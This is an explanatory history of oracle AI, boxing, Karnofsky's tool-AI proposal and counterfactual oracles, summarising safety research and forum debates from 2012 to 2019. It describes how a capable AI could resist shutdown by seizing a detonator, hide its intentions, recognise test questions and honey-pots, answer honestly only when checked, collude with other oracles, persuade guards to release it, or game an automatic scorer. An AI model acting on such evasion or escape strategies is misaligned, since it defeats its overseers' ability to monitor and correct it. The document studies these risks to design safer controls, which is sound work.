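# Oracle AI, counterfactual oracles and the tool-AI debate, 2012 to 2019

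## What an oracle AI is, and the 2012 paper on controlling one

An oracle AI is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide what to do. It does not move money, run a laboratory or send messages on its own. Between 2012 and 2019, several researchers asked whether this restriction, or a similar one, could make a very capable AI safe to use. The encyclopedia of LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name.

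The AI at issue was a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at achieving goals across domains. Researchers mostly pictured it as an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. They expressed the goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can on average. If the number counts paperclips, a weak agent runs a reasonably good factory, but a superintelligent one has reason to take over the world's steel supply and to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could make no more paperclips once it was off.

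In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) started from the common view that a highly intelligent system can have almost any motivation, so greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal. They pointed out that people want survival, autonomy, pleasure and many other things at once, and that a goal picked at random would leave out most of these.

One response was to get the goal right. The Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the name Friendly AI for an AI designed to have goals that are safe for humanity. For Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "friendly" covers whatever constraints keep a superintelligent system from harming humans, deliberately or by accident. Nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI. The oracle proposal was an attempt to manage without one by leaving the goal imperfect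 and restricting what the machine could do to pursue it. The most literal version is boxing, which means confining an AI physically and limiting what passes in and out.

Bostrom compared the oracle with other designs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The researcher Katja Grace gives his definitions in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a summary for an online reading group. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, and Bostrom's reason is that anyone who means to contain a genie tightly might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. But he also thought that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle that writes plans does much of a genie's work if an obedient reader carries them out.

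Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, had argued in an earlier essay, which Grace quotes, that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals of some kind. He reasoned that very few of the possible replies to a hard question are right, so a system that reliably finds them must steer its own reasoning towards them. It has to decide what to study, which evidence to weigh and perhaps how to improve its own code. In the version of the argument on LessWrong, this soon becomes dangerous, because more computing power also helps in finding right answers, and the matter outside the box could be made into a great deal of computing hardware. The argument shows that some part of an oracle must select answers, but it is much less clear whether that part must have a goal about the outside world. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained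 in 2012 that the Oxford paper simply assumed an agent in a box.

### The question and the assumed machine

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had to assume the AI was an agent, because they wanted to know whether an AI that would be unsafe if free could be safe as an oracle. An AI with no dangerous tendencies would not need to be confined, so studying one would teach them nothing about confining a dangerous AI.

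To keep the discussion concrete, the 2012 paper assumes that the oracle runs on one physical substrate, such as a particular computer in a particular building, so that "inside" and "outside" have a meaning. It also assumes that operators can easily reset the oracle to an earlier state, and that its background knowledge sits in detachable read-only modules. Operators can then run the oracle without, say, its knowledge of human psychology, or give it an altered version and see how the answers change. These are generous assumptions. An AI that had developed across a network, with its knowledge mixed into its reasoning, would have none of these features, and much of what follows would be harder to apply to it.

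The builders also need the oracle to be accurate, and accuracy is hard to specify. Take the question "Will this drug cure the disease?" A bare "yes" may be true of a drug that also destroys the liver, while a complete answer, down to the position of every molecule in the patient, would be true but useless. A good answer leaves out nearly everything, and to choose what to leave out, the oracle must understand what the questioner cares about and how they will interpret the words. Programmers don't yet know how to write all this down as an instruction to "tell the truth". Answering open questions in ordinary language is plausibly an AI-complete problem, a term that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom explain by analogy with the hardest class of problems in computer science. An AI that could solve such a problem could reasonably be expected to solve all the other major problems in AI too. The builders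 therefore can't count on an oracle having only modest abilities, and the same abilities would be useful to an AI that was free to act in the world.

### Limiting what the oracle can do

The simplest controls limit what an oracle can do without changing its goals. The first is physical security, which includes a sealed machine, no network connection, guards and a way to shut it down. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought builders should always use these measures, but that they were "not enough to ensure safe OAI" (OAI is their abbreviation for oracle AI). Physical barriers can stop signals and robots, but they don't protect against the oracle's answer, which has to get out.

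Operators can reduce an oracle's influence over its readers by limiting the length of its answers. A one-bit reply, yes or no, leaves much less room for persuasion or hidden instructions than a page of prose, but it is also less useful. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is enough to choose among known options but far too little to design a new engine. The limit has to cover the whole series of questions, because thousands of short replies can together carry as much information as one long message.

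Resetting the oracle after each answer addresses that last difficulty. If the operators restore it to its starting state every time, it cannot remember its questioners or carry a scheme from one conversation to the next. The paper says that there are many ways around this and that it is useful only for certain kinds of AI. A reset does not undo an answer's effects on the outside world. The answer can still change what people ask next, or leave a trace that a later copy will recognise.

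The most elaborate form of confinement puts the AI in a virtual world and gives it no hint that anything exists outside. Builders could nest several such worlds, so that an AI that broke out of one would find itself in another. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom strongly criticized this idea and warned that relying on it naively is dangerous. To fool a superintelligence, a simulation would have to be free even of flaws that humans can't see. An oracle is also supposed to answer questions about the real world, and those questions reveal facts about it.

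### Changing what the oracle aims at

If a boxed oracle can still affect the world through its answers, its builders might try to give it goals that make this influence harmless. The simplest way is to give it rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known example, but they wouldn't work in practice because "human" and "harm" are no easier to define than the values the laws are meant to protect. "Thinking Inside the Box" treated rules about space and time as more promising. An oracle might care only about events inside a given volume and before a given moment, and so have no stake in what happens to the rest of the planet. Even these terms need definitions that still hold when the AI revises its understanding of physics, a problem researchers had only begun to formalise. Still, the paper suggested that a few good ideas might make such restrictions precise enough to code.

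Training by feedback avoids the need for definitions. The trainers reward the oracle for good behaviour and let it work out the pattern. However, many patterns fit the same examples. "Answer truthfully" and "give the answer the trainers will approve" earn the same reward as long as the trainers can spot every falsehood, but they can lead to different answers once the oracle knows something the trainers don't. The 2012 paper compares the problem to overfitting, in which a learning system matches its training examples but goes wrong on new ones.

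Builders could instead make the oracle safe by giving it a Friendly utility function, but the oracle was meant for the case where they don't have one. Partial success might still help, since a slightly wrong goal should do less damage in a confined AI than in an unconfined one.

A high discount rate makes the oracle value rewards less the later they come. Suppose that each day's delay halves a reward's value. A reward thirty days away is then worth about a billionth of the same reward now, so the oracle has almost no reason to pursue a slow plan to take over the world. But a reward one hour away keeps about 97% of its value, so a quick plan remains almost as attractive as before. The oracle would also give almost no weight to damage that occurs next month, including damage from its own answers.

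The most mathematical of the methods is calculated indifference, which adjusts the utility function so that the AI has nothing to gain from influencing one particular event. Armstrong had developed it in *Utility indifference* (2010), which gives the example of a guard with a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns on its makers. An ordinary agent would try to seize the detonator or win over the guard. Armstrong proposes wiring the explosives through a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, so that they go off if X = 1 but not in the very rare case that X = 0.

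Consider all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Let U₀ be the average utility of those where X = 0, and U₁ the average where X = 1. The new utility function v equals the old one, u, wherever X = 0. Wherever X = 1,

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average of v over the worlds with X = 1 is then U₁ − U₁ + U₀, which is U₀, the same as in the worlds where the AI survives. Suppose, for example, that survival is worth 100 to the AI, destruction is worth 0, and the explosives go off 99 times in 100 unless the AI disarms them. Under u, the AI expects 1 if it leaves the wiring alone and 100 if it disarms it. Under v, it expects 100 either way, so it gains nothing by disarming the wiring. Armstrong proves that, up to the moment of X, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion. The correction is attractive because nobody has to understand u to apply it.

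One reader of Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that the trick requires a utility function that is a separate, legible part of the code, which a real AI may not have. Another observed that the modified AI behaves exactly as if it were certain that the explosives would fail. It would therefore still hide its intentions, since the guard might have other ways of stopping it, and wait until it could beat them all. Armstrong agreed with this description and claimed only that the AI might neutralise the other defences first, which would give people time. In his report, he adds that an AI which rewrites itself might remain technically indifferent while defeating the purpose of the indifference. In the same thread he mentioned a different use, making an oracle indifferent to the effects of its own answers, which he later developed in *Good and safe uses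 of AI Oracles* (2017).

The 2012 paper describes motivational control as a whole as "potentially promising", provided researchers first understand AI motivation much better. That seems fair, because calculated indifference removes one specific incentive exactly, which is more than the other methods achieve, but a builder would have to know in advance which incentives to remove.

### Checking the oracle's behaviour

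Because no control was certain to work, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed ways of catching a bad oracle early. Operators can mix in test questions whose answers they already know. They can set up honey-pots, which are tempting resources placed where the oracle isn't permitted to go, and watch whether it tries to reach them. They can also ask several differently built oracles the same question and treat disagreement as a warning.

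Each of these works well against an oracle that is careless or not very bright. A superintelligent one may recognise the test questions and avoid the honey-pots. Agreement between oracles is weak evidence if they all have the same reason to mislead, and they may not need to communicate to collude. The paper cites *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who cannot talk to each other still coordinate by picking the option that each expects the others to find obvious, and similar machines could do this at least as well.

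### Why the answers matter more than the walls

Even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world when people act on its answers, as when a factory makes a drug it recommended. It may also persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky had tested this in role-plays, which the paper cites. He played the boxed AI and tried, by typed conversation alone, to persuade a volunteer guard to let him out. He won some of these games but kept the transcripts private, so the games are weak evidence about machines. They do show that some people who were confident they would never open the box opened it. Detaching the oracle's module on human psychology would make such persuasion harder, but the oracle would then be worse at every question involving people.

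An oracle could also cause harm without deceiving anyone. Grace notes, from Bostrom's book, that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended. She adds her own concern about genies that describe their plans before acting, which also applies to any oracle that proposes plans. A plan can have far more consequences than the machine could describe in a conversation, so it must select which ones to mention. If its model of what people value is wrong, it can't reliably identify the consequences that would alarm them.

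The choice of questions is a safety measure. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish predictions, where the questioner asks what will happen, from problems, where the questioner asks how to bring something about. Asking what the harvest will be if rainfall drops by a tenth calls for a prediction, while asking how to double the harvest poses a problem. The oracle answers a problem with a plan selected from an enormous range, with side effects that nobody else has thought through. Predictions carry less of this risk, although people who read a forecast may act on it and so change the outcome.

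For either sort of question, it helps if people can check the answer without trusting the oracle, as they can with a mathematical proof. It also helps if they can undo any action they take based on the answer. For example, a city that changes its traffic lights on an oracle's advice can change them back, whereas a laboratory can't recall a new microbe after releasing it.

People can also check an oracle statistically, by examining a random sample of its answers. If 0.3% of all its answers are false, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no false ones is 0.997 to the power 1,000, or about 5%. A clean sample of that size is therefore decent evidence that the rate of false answers is below roughly three in a thousand. It is poor evidence that the rate is much lower, because even at a rate of one in a thousand, the sample would be clean about 37% of the time.

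The calculation assumes that the checkers choose answers at random and can recognise those that are false or literally true but badly misleading. Above all, it assumes that the oracle cannot tell which answers they will check. An oracle that could tell would be able to give the checkers a thousand honest answers and everyone else false ones, making the 5% meaningless. This is a serious worry because some kinds of answer are far easier to check than others, and a clever oracle could work out which. Even a low rate of false answers may not be reassuring. If exactly one of an oracle's 100,000 answers is a disastrous lie, a random sample of a thousand will miss it 99 times in 100.

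Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey "a generally discouraging exercise". Apart from the physical measures, the methods they found were "variously insufficient, problematic, or even dangerous", though they thought the field was so undeveloped that a little effort might bring a lot of progress. Still, they judged the problems of accuracy and containment "strictly simpler" than the general problem of AI safety, because an oracle's builders can confine it to a box as well as use every method for controlling its goals, and many of those methods work better inside a box. They wrote that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous", and saw this as a reason to steer research on highly intelligent AI towards the oracle model.

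## Tool AI: Karnofsky's proposal and the replies to it

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed the AI would be an agent and asked how to confine it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) asked why a very capable AI would have to be an agent. He published the post on LessWrong in May 2012 to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a Friendly AI reliable enough to release. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because its makers would be risking the world on a complex theory that no experiment had tested. He also thought the Singularity Institute had ignored a safer option, which he called tool AI.

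### What makes a program a tool

Karnofsky defined a tool by contrasting it with an agent. Both programs calculate which action A would most increase a quantity P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable intermediate results and other high-scoring actions, and the user decides what to do.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It compares possible routes and shows the fastest on a map, and a driver who hates motorways can change the settings to get a different one. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to this behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but the program does not work to maximise a single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

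Karnofsky insisted that a tool was not an oracle, because a tool has no goals. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an unsafe agent in a box or an agent with a utility function carefully designed to make it want to answer helpfully. He thought such a function would be about as hard to write as a Friendly utility function. A year earlier, though, he had called the same design "a form of Oracle". A tool is also an oracle if the term covers any AI that affects the world only through its answers, so his distinction concerns how the system works internally.

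The proposal depends on programmers being able to separate calculating from acting. Karnofsky thought that intelligence probably involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying out any, though he was not highly confident of this. If so, programmers can make the program display the scored options instead of acting on them. The program might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to manipulate people deliberately.

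Karnofsky also thought that programmers would build tools by default, because practically all existing software could run as one. He believed such a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Researchers could even use it to work on the institute's own problem, Friendly AI, by asking it questions, inspecting its reasoning, and testing a proposed utility function before giving it to an agent.

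Karnofsky had heard three main objections. One was that a very capable AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. He also expected that any program able to improve itself would already be a powerful tool. Another objection was that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. Karnofsky defined a tool as a program that treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, reports this and explains why. People could review these reports, then let the tool gather data on its own in areas where the reviews had gone well.

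The remaining objection was that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not wait for Friendly AI theory either, and that stopping such people required security measures.

### The program in the Tallinn emails

Karnofsky had worked out much of this in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In the published correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a few lines of code that Karnofsky wrote to show what he had in mind. The program does the following:

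1. It works out what the user wants and turns this into a utility function.
2. It goes through all possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores each outcome with the utility function and remembers the best action so far.
4. It reports the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He pictured it as the human method of prediction running on much better hardware, and asked Tallinn which step worried him. Tallinn chose prediction. He had already asked what would stop a machine given an extremely hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, from commandeering resources to answer it. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that a computer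 applying a formula to data doesn't interfere with the world.

Tallinn also worried that, even if the prediction step were harmless, anyone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next action and carries it out. For example, the program could query it for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, but he was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world. He considered it safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. This claim is much narrower than "tools are safe", and it leaves the problem of misuse unsolved.

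By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about likelihood. Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, have no harmful side effects, and not be used to create a different kind of AI. Karnofsky thought the first general AI would very probably be such a tool, unless narrower programs transformed the field first.

### How a program finds a plan

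Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky's post later in 2012. He rejected the distinction between tools and oracles by calling the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He thought four parts of Karnofsky's program were "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they worked: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without examining every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user.

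Karnofsky's code simply goes through all possible actions, but no real planner can do that. Even Google Maps can't check every route. Yudkowsky said that he would begin with A* search, a standard method that keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h is never too high, the first complete route that the method selects is as cheap as any. When this takes too long, programmers can multiply h by some number w greater than 1. The search then heads more directly for the destination and usually examines fewer routes, but the result may cost up to w times as much as the best one. With w = 1.5 and a best route of 40 minutes, the program might return a route of 60.

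Route planning is an easy case because good estimates of the remaining distance are available. A computer can calculate exactly what any series of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, but it has no similarly convenient way to measure how many turns separate two positions. Yudkowsky recounted that researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. To do better than humanity at such problems, a planner would have to do original research and write its own programs.

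Yudkowsky's argument weakens Karnofsky's first premise without refuting it. Programmers can still leave out the code that carries out the final plan, but the calculating step now includes decisions about what to investigate and which new programs to run, and these are actions of a sort. Bostrom later described the danger in a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Software clever enough to plan its own search might come up with a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. It could carry out that plan only if the search process could affect things outside itself, which Karnofsky's fixed data and display-only output were meant to prevent. Yudkowsky's argument implies that programmers would have to ensure this at every stage of the search, which is harder than leaving out the code that carries out the final plan.

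### Explaining a plan that nobody can check

The display step was also difficult. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue selected a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, the user may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring plans that people can understand could help, but the program would then have to predict how its explanation will affect the user's beliefs and choose an explanation on that basis.

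Yudkowsky illustrated the risk with an example from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon and that its report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide after reading this. The patient does, so the forecast comes true, and the plan gets a perfect score because the disease is gone at no cost.

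In a LessWrong discussion titled *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant answered that the machine in this story is still built like an agent. A tool, the participant argued, would choose its answer separately from how to present it, so it would not pick words for their effect on the patient. This is a good reply for Karnofsky's code, which scores the actions first and writes the report afterwards.

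However, it doesn't settle how the report should be written. Like an oracle, the program has to leave out nearly everything, and it can choose well only if it has information about what people care about. In the comments on his reply, Yudkowsky described two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that she values the music may not list its loss as an effect. A user can recover some of what is missing by asking the right follow-up question, but only if they already suspect that something is missing.

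### Whether tools are the default

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, factory robots move on their own, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. In other software, asking a person is often not worthwhile. These examples refute the claim that practically all software is built as a tool. They are weaker evidence against Karnofsky's other claim, that most software could run as one, since engineers could make a factory robot display its next movement and wait for approval, though the robot would then work poorly.

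Yudkowsky thought that building a program able to solve the problems of Friendly AI would require much of the same understanding as solving them directly. He didn't call it impossible, since human philosophers do that kind of work, but he thought it would be an enormous achievement in itself, not a shortcut. He also argued that tools and agents would be much more alike internally than they appeared from the outside, so both would need the same specialists. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said that a Friendly AI team might well use a tool AI in its research if it found a safe way to do so.

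Karnofsky had complained that the institute had published practically nothing on why an advanced AI would have to be an agent. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, because many respected researchers had their own favourite solutions and tool AI was not among them. Muehlhauser was more conciliatory, writing after he read a draft of Karnofsky's post that the complaint about tools was among those that were "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky quoted this at the top of the post and counted it in the institute's favour.

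Yudkowsky also conceded that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and that doing without self-modification would remove one part of the problem. He admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestion. This gap is important because human approval is the main safeguard in Karnofsky's proposal.

### AIXI and Google Maps

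The debate continued in the comments, where Karnofsky sketched a tool version of AIXI as a more exact example. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers a vast range of programs that might explain its sensory input and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Yudkowsky had said that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward.

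Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that AIXI could not be turned into a tool in this way. The programs inside it predict the next sensory signal, a 1 or a 0, and nobody knows what their internal workings refer to. One program might model the world as atoms and another as something no human has thought of. No part is labelled "the patient" or "the road", so a user could not state a goal about either, and the plans AIXI produces are only sequences of output signals.

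Karnofsky replied that he wasn't recommending AIXI. Google Maps's calculations don't resemble his own thinking either, and he couldn't understand a printout of them, but its programmers had given it a display that he could understand. He saw no reason why programmers couldn't keep doing this as software improved. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far simpler than a mind. The winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest for film recommendations combined 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Yudkowsky's own plans for Friendly AI also required parts of the machine to stay understandable, and he guessed that this might account for 30% of the total difficulty.

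They did not agree. Karnofsky accepted that advanced AI might need methods quite unlike those of ordinary software, but he still didn't see why programmers would have to prove a design safe before running it. He suspected that the Netflix programmers had good ways of understanding their system, and suggested that the institute give real examples of the tool approach failing. By then they disagreed partly about a factual question, which was how well people can understand the software they build.

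### A plan to use the tool as an agent

In a 2014 post, *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argued that when a tool looks for the best way to reach almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This is because the tool plans with the resources its owner has, which include the tool itself, and it may be cleverer than anyone else available. The plan need not be explicit about this. It might be a complicated scheme that has this result, or it might lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

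A commenter objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would stop. Armstrong replied that even if a tool suggests a plan and then stops, the plan can still turn it into an agent. He acknowledged that he had shown this only for a toy example, and that it would take much longer to work out how far it applied to real systems.

If the tool openly recommends its own promotion, the owner can refuse. Armstrong added that a tool might conceal this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its makers had given it, but Karnofsky's tool has no preferences of that kind. *Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, describes a danger that requires no wish to deceive. A plan that people abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal, so a program that scores plans by their likely results will favour plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late.

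This depends on what the program predicts. If it predicts what will happen when people receive the plan, it has to account for whether they will carry it out, and it will favour plans that keep their cooperation. If it assumes that they will follow every step, it gives no advantage to plans that are hard to abandon, but it may recommend plans that real people would never finish. A builder could reasonably accept that drawback, but would need to have foreseen the problem.

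### Whether agents would win anyway

Gwern argued that, partly for economic reasons, people would choose agents even if tools were safer. If a human check takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. Any further gain requires shortening or removing the check. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs but still improved the results by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

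Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think and what experiment to try next can learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern added a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help. It concerns only performance, so it doesn't show that an agent that can refrain from acting is as safe as a program that has no means to act.

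Gwern also questioned Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, their choices change the traffic, and Google uses what it learns to adjust the service and attract more users. He suggested that Google Maps, considered together with the company and the drivers, might be a "secret agent".

Gwern has since revised the essay, which now discusses GPT-4, so not all of it counts as a forecast. But he was right that people would build agents. As of late 2026, the leading models work as agents, often for long stretches. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that the best public models could complete, about half the time, mostly software-based tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

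Karnofsky was therefore wrong to expect that advanced AI would remain a tool by default, at least for the leading systems. The success of agents shows that they are useful and that companies are willing to build them, but it doesn't settle his separate claim about safety, because it doesn't show whether an equally capable program that only displayed its plans would have misled its users. Some evidence on this comes from Gwern, who had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool might come to behave like an agent until he saw how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Imitating an agent in text is still far from pursuing a goal of one's own, but it makes it harder to assume that a tool won't behave like an agent.

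### What Karnofsky took back

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how his view of AI risk had changed. He recalled wondering why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about giving AI the right goals. He had guessed that they had strong reasons they weren't bothering to explain, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a "strong candidate" for one.

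Karnofsky gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more AI researchers and found that many were uninterested in the risks but had no concrete grounds for dismissing them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher answer it with anything like his distinction between tools and agents. This made him think the distinction was less likely to matter at all. In September 2016, however, he withdrew only his explanation of other people's silence, which could be wrong even if tools were perfectly safe.

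By then he also had technical doubts. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make it easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Together with deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, it also seemed to make a program's inner workings extremely hard to understand, and he had been counting on people being able to inspect them. He concluded that the tool approach was more likely to be infeasible than he had once thought, but he did not rule it out.

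## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Karnofsky hoped to avoid building an agent at all, but Armstrong kept the 2012 assumption that the oracle is an agent and made it more pessimistic. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (November 2017), he and Xavier O'Rorke imagined an oracle of unlimited ability that would gain more by escaping than by answering any question. Such an oracle would choose its words to get itself released. They wanted to remove its reason to do this while leaving it a reason to answer well. In his forum announcement, *Oracle paper*, Armstrong compared this to a cryptography problem in which Alice must get an answer from her oracle without letting key information reach an eavesdropper, Eve.

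"Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles" (2017) proposed two designs. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the rare cases where no person sees its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe in advance.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The counterfactual oracle grew out of utility indifference, Armstrong's 2010 method, which the 2012 paper called calculated indifference. In the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he suggested sending an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them before anyone saw them. A reader thought it would be simpler to make the AI certain that its answers would be deleted. Armstrong preferred to change what the AI valued, because an oracle with that certainty would conclude that the impossible had happened whenever someone read its answer.

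In a later post, *An Oracle standard trick*, he recommended the method as a default for any oracle whose design allowed it. He stressed that the oracle would have no false beliefs. It would know that people would probably read its message, but it would act as if they never would. *Trustworthy answers via indifference* applies this to a one-bit answer. The AI acts as if nobody will read its output and as if that output decides whether some event X happens, and it incurs a penalty c for choosing X. It therefore chooses X only if X would add more than c to the quantity it maximises, and people can learn from the single bit whether X would.

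By 2016, in *True answers from AI*, Armstrong called the deletion "erasure" and represented it as a low-probability random event E. That July, he posted a first draft of the paper in *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016). The draft included a third oracle, which existed in a virtual world for a limited time, but he found that this design, unlike the other two, was not robust to slight mistakes in building it.

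### How the counterfactual oracle works

Suppose that Alice wants to know a company's profit next year. Call the profit F and the oracle's answer o. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The oracle produces o, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure, ε, is small.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and the episode ends. Only then does Alice read the answer.
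4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. The episode stays open until the profit is known, when an automatic system compares it with o and pays the reward.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which the true expected value earns the best expected score. In slides for a talk, Armstrong, in *AI safety*, used the rule

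S(F, o) = 2oF − o².

Let m be the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The expected reward is then

ε(2om − o²) = ε(m² − (o − m)²),

which is highest when o = m. Suppose that, with no forecast, the profit is equally likely to be 2 or 10, so that m = 6. An answer of 6 has an expected score of 36 in the event of an erasure. An answer of 5 has an expected score of 35, and an answer of 10 only 20. Multiplying all three by ε doesn't change their order, so an ideal oracle gives the same answer whether erasures happen once in ten questions or once in a million. An oracle that has to learn from its rewards is less fortunate. If ε is 1/100, it gets one useful lesson for every hundred questions.

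The oracle gains no reward by writing an answer that would persuade Alice to release it. If she reads the answer, the reward is already fixed at 0, and if the process erases the answer, it can't persuade her.

The slides also cover conditional questions, such as what the profit would be if the company closed a factory. The oracle earns a reward only if the answer is erased and the factory closes, and its best answer is the expected profit given both events.

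### What has to be true for this to work

The automatic scorer must be safe from manipulation, because it processes the answers that people don't read. A numerical answer can be scored with a little arithmetic, which leaves almost nothing to attack. But scoring an essay requires a program that can judge essays, and a superintelligence might find text that makes the program award full marks. In the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asked how anyone could make the scorer and the box secure against a superintelligence. Another replied that a contest then under way was partly meant to answer that question.

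The oracle must also be episodic, meaning that it tries to maximize only the reward for the current question, which is settled before anyone asks the next. A reader of Armstrong's announcement described what might happen otherwise. The oracle could answer every question with the same manipulative message, K. Even if the process erased K many times, Alice would eventually read it and free the oracle, which would then take as much reward as it could. Armstrong replied that an episodic oracle has no reason to do this, since the episode ends before Alice reads K. When the reader asked whether he was assuming that the AI would behave well, he answered that the builders supply the reward, so they can define it to cover a single episode and train the oracle on it. This is a good answer if the builders can write the goal directly. If they have to train it, they face the difficulty from 2012 that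 more than one goal can fit the same rewards.

A question for a counterfactual oracle needs an outcome that the system can measure after the oracle's answer is erased and before the episode ends. The question could be about next year's profit but not about the best form of government, which the system can't measure. A question about the year 2150 would keep the episode open until then.

Finally, Alice must not ask again after an erasure, whether she asks the same oracle or a second one. If she did and read the new answer, the first oracle would have to predict the effects of an oracle's advice, and two oracles could end up supporting each other's manipulative forecasts. Another reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be ignored too, so that Alice could safely repeat the question. Armstrong pointed out that n erasures in a row have a probability of only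 εⁿ, and that they would probably make Alice behave strangely. With ε at 1/100 and three questions, every answer would describe a one-in-a-million world in which Alice was very frustrated. He thought it better to make ε smaller and forbid repeats.

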